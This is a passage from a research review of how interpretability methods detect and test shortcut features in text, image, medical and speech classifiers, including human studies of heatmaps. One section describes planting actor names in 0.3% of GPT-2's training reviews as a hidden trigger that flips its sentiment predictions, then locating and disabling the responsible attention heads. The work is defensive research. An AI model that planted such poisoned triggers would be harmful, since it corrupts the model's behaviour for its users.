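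The problem is worst for researchers who study features inside a network, because a network has so many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called latents, and many respond to something a person can name, such as punctuation or legal terms. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a small language model for those associated with the sentiment of film reviews.

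Enkhbayar gave each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label, and then fitted a regression on the latents and knockoffs together. A latent with no link to the label should score below its knockoff about as often as above it, so the number of latents that score clearly below their knockoffs estimates how many score clearly above by chance. With a target of 10% false findings, 129 latents passed, which means at most 11 scored below their knockoffs by the margin required to pass.

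Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't establish that. A latent may fail because there were too few reviews, and one that carries a spurious correlation could well pass, since it really is associated with the label. Knockoffs protect against chance associations, but they don't show which latents a classifier uses.

### UNMASK: from text patterns to tested edits

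Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put screening and editing together in one automatic procedure for text classifiers. Their main test was MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with stronger pretraining, and then went through six steps:

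1. GPT-4o reads small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
2. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of 625 patterns were left.
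3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 training pairs and tests it against each label on 70% of them, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a minimum odds ratio of 1.5. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%. Further filters and a ranking reduced the list to ten.
4. For each pattern, the program looks at the conflicting examples that contain it. The pattern stays on the list if the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than it does when the pattern is absent.
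5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs that contain the pattern, changing as little as possible. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the correct label is still the same.
6. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

Step 3 involves 516 tests (172 patterns times three labels). Without a correction, about 26 of them could come out significant by chance. The second round on fresh pairs also helps guard against these false positives.

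The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. These are some of them:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
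| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

All ten patterns were correlated with a label in the data and passed the check on conflicting examples for both models. That evidence alone would suggest that RoBERTa used all ten as shortcuts, but the edits didn't confirm four of them. The clearest case is the pattern with "there" and "no". In 78 edited pairs, removing it had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91) but lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points. Both models could have learned the correlation, but apparently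 only BERT came to depend on it.

The last row seems to leave open whether the model relies on the pattern. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the patterns that the edits confirmed for BERT, but only 27 pairs were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They nevertheless take the result as a sign that even a very strong correlation need not lead to reliance.

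A reviewer read 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found five that had blurred the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If each of these had cut a model's confidence in the correct label from 100% to zero, they would have lowered the average by 10 points, about as much as some of the effects in the table. Such borderline edits should have a much smaller effect. A change of meaning should also have affected both BERT and RoBERTa, but for three patterns the edits didn't affect RoBERTa.

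Both models responded to the removal of shared words, so that argument doesn't help there, but a separate test on HANS does. BERT scored about 52%, barely better than guessing, on this set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the lines of code as group labels and retrained BERT to rely less on the patterns, which raised its score to 65%.

They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the patterns were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect, and they conclude that the procedure correctly found no shortcuts. But a sentiment classifier very likely makes some use of such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replaced "terrible" with other negative words, and a long review contains plenty more. The result suggests only that the classifier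 doesn't depend on these particular words.

Editing a feature can show that a classifier uses it, but not whether it is spurious. In a collection of online comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of all. Many edits removed several patterns at once, so 67 points is an upper limit for the insults alone. BERT clearly uses insults, but they aren't a spurious feature, because they are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

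### Grading the evidence

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study multiple-choice questions about medical images, which a model can sometimes answer without using the image. They grade candidates on what they call an evidence ladder.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Screened candidate | A rule or a model flags a possible cue |
| Ablation-supported | Models can still answer when part of the input, such as the image, is missing |
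| Repair-supported | A minimal edit that removes the cue changes the models' behaviour |
| Expert-validated | An expert judges that the edited question is medically valid and the cue is weaker |

Many candidates never get past the lowest grade. The screening found 4,970 arrows, circles and other markings in 13,940 images, but that count doesn't show whether the models rely on them. When Wang and colleagues erased such markings from 200 images, some models that had often mentioned them lost little accuracy, while one lost 3.75 points.

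The evidence on answer length is stronger. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Editing the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. The edits might have just made the questions harder, so the team checked which wrong answers the models moved to. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. If the questions had only become harder, the errors should have spread over all the wrong options, although the edits may also have made some options more plausible in other ways.

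Some cues can't be removed safely. The team confirmed nine cases in which a device or surgical material revealed the answer. Erasing a tube from a scan also changes the scan's medical content, so the team prefers to drop such questions.

The top grade is more about whether the edit is valid than how the model behaves, so it makes sense to get the expert's opinion before trusting a repair. Reviewers found 142 of 150 sampled edits to answer options medically valid.

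### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can also change the network's internal values instead of its input. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* with GPT-2, an early language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They planted one actor's name in favourable reviews and another's in unfavourable ones, using only 0.3% of the training data. Putting the "bad" actor into favourable reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into unfavourable reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

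To locate the shortcut, the researchers ran the model on a favourable review with the bad actor's name and again with a random name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, but gave one component the value it had in the second. If this changed the prediction, the component carried some of the name's effect. Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the late layers, where each head copies information from one word's position to another's. Transferring the identified components' values from reviews with the bad actor's name to reviews with a random name lowered accuracy by 11 points. The name itself lowered it by 19.5 points, so these components account for a little over half of the effect.

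Head-based Token Attribution turns this finding into an explanation method. The score of word i is

HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × LD(xᵢWₕ)

The sum covers the heads that have a large effect on the label. Aₕ(i) is the weight head h gives to word i when the model makes its prediction, and xᵢWₕ is the information the head would copy from that word. LD converts this information into a difference between the scores of the two labels. If a head gives a name a weight of 0.5 and the difference is 4, the head adds 2 to the name's total, whereas it would add 0.04 for a word with the same difference but a weight of 0.01.

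The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, with a wider gap between the two sets of scores, and it needs one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. But it also gives high scores to words like "good", so a high score alone doesn't identify a shortcut. Switching off the heads is more informative. It cut the average damage from misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point, though unfavourable reviews with the good actor still lost about 11 points.

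Other shortcuts are harder to remove. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. They scored each neuron in the last layer by how much of its Grad-CAM map fell on the patch, then disconnected those that scored above 0.7. In one network, this raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a pasted-in patch only from 37% to 40%. Other neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, so disconnecting them too would have removed information about the disease.

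Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate such mixtures, and a standard test measures how well they do it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the test, which originally needed a person to choose the latents, and *SAEBench* (2025) includes it in a larger set of benchmarks. The data are short professional biographies. Researchers train a simple classifier on a language model's activations to tell, say, professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. They train another classifier to predict gender, find the latents that contribute most to it, and set those latents to zero in the profession classifier. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, the test does this without retraining the classifier. The score is

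S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these were 60%, 75% and 90%, S would be 0.5, because the removal would have achieved half of the possible improvement.

Actual scores can be far lower. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, removed 20 latents from a small model and got scores between 0.003 and 0.066 for four pairs of professions. These scores don't show that the classifiers ignored gender, because information about gender may have been spread over more than 20 latents. Gadgil and colleagues give this explanation for the results of their weakest method. A low score can mean either that the feature is unimportant or that the removal was incomplete.

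An internal direction may also represent something other than its name suggests. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect 148 concepts, such as horses, from a network's activations. They then trained a second set on pictures that the first set had wrongly flagged, with no pictures of the concept itself. The second set was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. Much of a "horse" direction's accuracy may therefore come from things that often appear with horses. If so, an analyst who changes the network along that direction will also change how it represents those things.

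### A plausible story that failed its test

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the latents of a language model for 113 tasks. The classifiers were easy to inspect because people can read descriptions of the latents, and inspecting them exposed some problems in the data. In a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one latent did well (AUROC 0.82) even though it responded mainly to punctuation. The team checked the texts and found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

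In another dataset, of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of these sentences were indeed ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and contradicted 25% of the labels. An ordinary classifier trained directly on the activations led to the same discoveries in both datasets, so the readable latents were convenient but not essential.

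The descriptions also suggested why the classifiers did badly on unfamiliar data. One classifier, which had to detect the phrase "living room", worked on English sentences but did much worse on French translations. One of its eight latents responded to mentions of living rooms, but another supposedly responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Perhaps irrelevant latents like this one had been useful in the training data by coincidence and were now causing the errors.

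Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having another language model rank the latents by relevance and removing the least relevant ones. Keeping only the best latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on French and by 0.052 on a second task. Both gains were much smaller than the losses they were meant to explain. The figures for a third task contradict the paper's conclusion about it.

The main fault was in the latent that looked right. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for the English text but omitted the latent's dependence on language.

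### Training a model to give better explanations

When a heatmap shows a classifier using the background, it is tempting to train the classifier until the heatmap looks right. Explanation-guided learning does this by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = L_pred + λ L_exp

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_exp penalises explanations that differ from a human's idea of the relevant evidence, and λ sets the balance between the two. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether classifiers with better-looking explanations also behave better. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. The classifiers learned these shortcuts and became less accurate when the shortcuts were assigned at random.

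Some of the training methods penalised attribution outside the clothing or rewarded maps that matched its outline. They increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Another method used the same outlines to remove the background and trained the network on the clothing alone. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ using the same test accuracy they report, so all the accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated.

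They also measured reliance without heatmaps, by showing the networks images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on cut-out clothing shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, especially for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so remains after the clothing is cut out.

In one case, the coloured square matched the class in 95% of the training images, and the team combined all the training methods. The network became more accurate with random squares and relied less on them, and its heatmaps shifted towards the clothing. But the heatmaps became worse at predicting which pixels affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training had changed the explanations more than the network's behaviour. Someone who checked this repair by looking at new heatmaps would have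 overestimated how much of the shortcut was gone.

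## Audits of medical classifiers

Medical classifiers learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Different hospitals have collected and labelled their own examples, so an auditor can check whether a model still works with other equipment and patients. But the auditor can't look up the right explanation, as they could with a planted shortcut.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

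The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues looked for explanations other than shortcuts, but simpler models showed the same loss, and it persisted when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The external data made it likely that the networks were using shortcuts, but didn't show which ones.

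Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted possible spurious features: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive. The model changed the lungs, as it should, but it often changed the letters and borders too.

They then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds as much and none lowered them as much.

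The explanations also revealed a weakness in the external test. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray also raised the odds. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too, so a network that used positioning would keep some of its accuracy there for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. That estimate is rough, because the edits show that letters and positioning affect the output but not how much of the accuracy depends on them.

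### Can a heatmap flag a wrong finding?

A doctor, unlike an auditor, needs to know whether one particular prediction is wrong and has no label to check it against. Developers often show a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping the doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether such maps can reveal individual errors after a model is moved to a new hospital.

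The study trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. It tested both models on new NIH patients and on patients at two external sites, for up to 12 findings such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each model made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions. A "flag" is a decision that the finding is present.

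| Site | X-rays | Source of labels | Wrong flags, DenseNet | Wrong flags, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | Radiology reports | 64% | 66% |
| Stanford | 720 | Consensus of three or five radiologists | 47% | 49% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 3,000 | Consensus of five radiologists | 57% | 63% |

To measure whether a map looks plausible, they used software to outline the chest in each X-ray and calculated the map's "enrichment":

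E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers)

E is 1 when the score is spread evenly across the picture. If the chest covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the score, E is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Dividing by the chest's share of the picture accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

Before the analysis, they specified three hypotheses:

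1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held only for DenseNet. Its Grad-CAM maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. Pooling the findings hid this change, because each hospital had a different mix of them. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital could use such shifts as a sign that its images differ from the training data, but not to tell whether the predictions have become worse.

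To test the second hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well enrichment and confidence each separate correct flags from wrong ones. They defined confidence as the distance between the model's output and its threshold for raising a flag.

| Site | DenseNet, enrichment | DenseNet, confidence | ViT, enrichment | ViT, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
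| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Enrichment was useful only for DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more useful. DenseNet's LIME and SHAP maps also became more informative in Hanoi, so the change wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

To test the third hypothesis, they fitted a formula on half of the NIH test patients. The formula combined the model's confidence with how closely its predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. Adding enrichment to the formula changed DenseNet's score by +0.002 on the other NIH patients, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the transformer, enrichment never raised the score by more than 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

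Enrichment made results worse in Hanoi because its relation to errors was the reverse of that at NIH. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, the wrong ones had slightly more concentrated maps, so the formula was fitted to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the correct flags had the more concentrated maps. A laboratory test on one dataset could not have revealed this reversal. Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign but did not reliably improve results.

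Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within single findings, DenseNet's median score was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The labels may also have contributed. Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the written reports didn't mention, and an accurate map of a real finding should look plausible.

Explanations helped a little with missed findings, whose maps were often more concentrated than those of correct negatives, probably because the evidence was strong but just below the threshold. Confidence already provided most of this information. With a formula refitted on local labels, enrichment raised the score by 0.03 to 0.05 at Stanford and by 0.02 for DenseNet in Hanoi.

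DenseNet's architecture helps to explain why the maps add so little. It averages its last feature maps over all N positions and passes the averages to a linear layer. If M(u) is the Grad-CAM map at position u before the removal of negative values (and up to a constant factor), z is the class score and b is a constant, then

Σ M(u) = N(z − b)

The map is therefore the class score distributed over the image. It also shows where the evidence lies, but that is usually in the chest even when the flag is confident but wrong.

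These results are good evidence against using this measure to warn doctors that a prediction may be wrong. They tell us less about whether explanations can find shortcuts. Comparing correct flags with wrong ones groups the examples by prediction, which gave a misleading answer for the invented horse classifier. An analyst who has the labels can avoid this grouping, but a doctor doesn't have them. Enrichment also counts everything inside the chest as plausible, including a pacemaker wire that the network might be using as a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

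Some errors came from the decision threshold, not from the image regions the models used. At Stanford, DenseNet detected under 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at NIH, although it still usually ranked X-rays with the condition above those without (AUROC 0.83). The threshold from NIH was wrong for Stanford, so searching the heatmaps of the missed cases for a shortcut would not have revealed the cause.

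### A shortcut from image preparation

Software that prepares the images can also introduce a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examines skull-stripping, a routine step that deletes everything except the brain from a scan. The study drew 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex from ADNI, a widely used research collection.

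They prepared eight versions of the scans, with or without the skull, and in the original greys or in pure black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. Converting the scans to black and white removes the texture of the brain tissue but keeps shapes. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, then tested the networks on scans from their own hospital in Graz, Austria.

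| Version of the scans | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy in Graz |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, original greys | 71% | 72% |
| Whole head, low threshold | 63% | 53% |
| Whole head, middle threshold | 73% | 52% |
| Whole head, high threshold | 78% | 70% |
| Skull-stripped, original greys | 82% | 73% |
| Skull-stripped, low threshold | 78% | 58% |
| Skull-stripped, middle threshold | 80% | 52% |
| Skull-stripped, high threshold | 82% | about 68% |

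Removing texture from skull-stripped ADNI scans lowered performance by at most 3.5 percentage points, so a network could do almost as well from shapes alone. LRP maps were concentrated at the brain's boundary. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping leads networks to rely on an artificial outline instead of changes in the tissue. In an earlier paper, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, the group had pointed out that skull-stripping creates new edges a network can use.

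It's debatable whether the outline is spurious, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the outline partly reflects this shrinkage. The Graz data are more informative than the heatmaps on this question. With the original grey levels, skull-stripping raised accuracy by ten points on ADNI but by less than one in Graz. The team also found that stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in Graz relative to ADNI. This fits their explanation, but the accuracy of one of the whole-head versions also fell from 73% to 52% without stripping, so something else about the Graz scans must have mattered too.

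They also applied SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, to the errors. For the skull-stripped network, the heatmaps of healthy people misclassified as patients formed two groups. One emphasised the temporal lobe and the other the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Alzheimer's disease affects both, so the groups don't point to an obvious fault.

Some of these people may not have been healthy. Tinauer and colleagues cite estimates that doctors' diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease have a sensitivity of 71–87% and a specificity of 44–71%. If the labels in ADNI have even roughly similar error rates, some of the apparent errors were correct predictions.

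### Ink, scalps and wires

Attribution maps are of little help with a feature that fills the whole picture, such as a body part. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for such features in models that take images and text and answer in text. Their method has four steps:

1. A separate model scores how well each of up to 20,000 words fits each image.
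2. For every word, a linear regression finds the direction inside the multimodal model that best predicts those scores.
3. The method measures how quickly the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", changes along that direction.
4. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose effect reliably differs from zero, after a correction for the number of words.

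The method resembles TCAV, but the user doesn't have to suspect a concept or collect examples of it. Janizek and colleagues first tested it on artificial pictures in which a feature's link to the label reversed after training. It got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for correlating the word scores with the model's answers. It failed on features defined by position, such as left and right, which heatmaps handle well.

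They then asked OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an openly available model, whether skin lesions were malignant. Adding examples with answers to the prompt improved its performance on darker skin but worsened it on lighter skin. The directions that pushed it towards "malignant" included those for "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin). But the images that most strongly activated these directions showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. At least one of these words appeared in every setting except lighter skin with examples in the prompt.

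The team tested this prediction by adding purple dots to generated pictures of skin without lesions. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in the same three settings and not in the fourth. This match across four settings is better evidence than a single successful edit. However, the dots may have looked like lesions rather than ink, so dots of another colour would have been a useful comparison. The test also doesn't show that ink caused the original changes in performance.

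In a larger version of the model, "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Generated pictures of faces and scalps also lowered it, compared with plain skin. On chest X-rays, one of the top words was "wiring", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because the equipment shows that a doctor already suspected illness.

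### Recordings without speech

An auditor can also remove the evidence that a classifier is supposed to use and see whether it still works. An earlier team detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one set of recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. They trained classifiers on full recordings, on the first second alone and on the parts without speech, and always tested them on new speakers.

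The table gives the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, for features from the speech network wav2vec 2.0. Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. One collection contained only people who stutter, so there the classifier had to identify the recording site.

| Collection | Task | Full recording | First second | No speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
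| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The last row shows that recordings can reveal where they were made even without speech, so a classifier could use this as a shortcut whenever patients and healthy people are recorded in different places. The clinical results are harder to interpret. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them has about three. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants were not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on the whole collection. Silence may also contain real evidence of dysarthria, which can affect breathing.

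Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for 88 standard acoustic features on TORGO. The most important features concerned loudness, which could be a shortcut because it depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. When they equalised the loudness of the recordings, other features became the most important, and the score rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.83 for full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 for the parts without speech.

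So loudness was not the only useful cue in the data. The original classifier may still have relied on loudness. Testing it on the equalised recordings without retraining would have checked this more directly. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the exact cues.

### Checking the reason for an error

An explanation can fit a classifier's errors and still be wrong when there is no known right answer to check it against. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a DenseNet and a ResNet trained on Stanford's X-rays, of which the DenseNet transferred less reliably to another collection. The DenseNet's heatmaps for collapsed lungs focused on the upper right lung. The paper suggests that the network had learned a template that suited Stanford's patients but not the new ones.

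That explanation may be right, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Labels recording where each collapse lies would allow a better test. If the explanation is correct, DenseNet should miss collapses elsewhere in the lungs more often, even among Stanford's own patients.

Shortcuts are easier to check when people can see and label them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is a strong clue to the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a DenseNet trained to detect collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without.

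Even this gap may not be entirely due to the shortcut, because patients who need a drain may have larger collapses that are easier to see. Erasing the drains from the images would help separate the two explanations. But Wang and colleagues found, with tubes in other scans, that erasing a medical device also changes the medical content of the image.

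## What people detect when shown explanations

A heatmap that accurately marks a shortcut helps only if the person looking at it recognizes the problem. In Ribeiro's wolf experiment, most students noticed the snow, but the ten photographs they saw included two errors that pointed to it. Later studies tested whether people also notice a shortcut when the predictions look fine, or when nobody has told them what to look for.

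### Five dog classifiers

For their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the predicted breed and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for each rating.

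Three of the five test conditions produced mistakes that were obvious without a heatmap. One model had learned from randomly shuffled labels, another had lost the trained values in its last layer, and a sound model had to classify dog breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three. The model with shuffled labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, and participants overwhelmingly said they had relied on the predicted breeds, not on the heatmaps.

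The remaining conditions were a sound model on familiar breeds and a model that had learned a shortcut. In the shortcut model's training data, every breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test photographs apparently had the same backgrounds, so the predictions would mostly have been right. These are the mean ratings:

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Shortcut model |
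|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants did not convincingly reject the shortcut model. This seems a little harsh for the first two methods, where participants rated the shortcut model more than 1.5 points below the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, however, the shortcut model scored slightly higher than the sound one, even though most participants said its heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected. Evidently, people didn't always reject a model when they noticed an odd heatmap.

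The study had no group without heatmaps, so the strange backgrounds alone may have made some participants suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like and might rely less on predicted labels in a field they don't know. Conflicting examples, such as a pug on a sand dune, would probably have helped, because they would have produced the visible errors participants were good at using.

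### Warning people about the shortcut

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which also measured how well explanations detect planted tags, stripes and blur, included an experiment with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and left the other group "blinded". Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, again from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

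| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Shortcut model, blinded | Sound model, informed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Informed participants conclusively rejected the shortcut model only with TCAV, and blinded participants did not conclusively reject it with any method. TCAV may have an advantage because it names the feature, so informed participants can look for the score of the concept they were warned about.

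The explanations had some effect on blinded participants, whose median rating for the shortcut model was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But the influential training images lowered the sound model's rating by just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. Informed TCAV users also rated both models one point lower than blinded TCAV users did, which left the gap between the models the same. The warning may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

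### Heatmaps or similar photographs

People often have to judge a single prediction instead of a whole model. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 non-experts. Each participant saw photographs with the network's predicted class and its confidence, and decided whether each prediction was right. Most participants also saw either a heatmap or the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the image, as measured inside the network. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

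| Visual aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (another attribution method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant, so Grad-CAM's information about the classifier didn't noticeably help people judge its predictions. The similar photographs helped a little on ImageNet, but on dog breeds, both the photographs and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at this.

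Two-thirds of the predictions in the test were wrong, so somebody who called every prediction wrong would have scored about 67%, which is better than any group did on dogs. Half of the wrong predictions were for images that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool the network. People did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs with the usual mix of right and wrong predictions, reaching about 85% accuracy when shown only the network's confidence and up to 89% when shown heatmaps.

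Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to what each aid lets people compare. A heatmap often highlights the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", the training photographs showed that lorikeets have a different pattern of colours. When it mistook one dog breed for another, the photographs often showed dogs that looked almost identical to the one being classified, which made the wrong breed more convincing.

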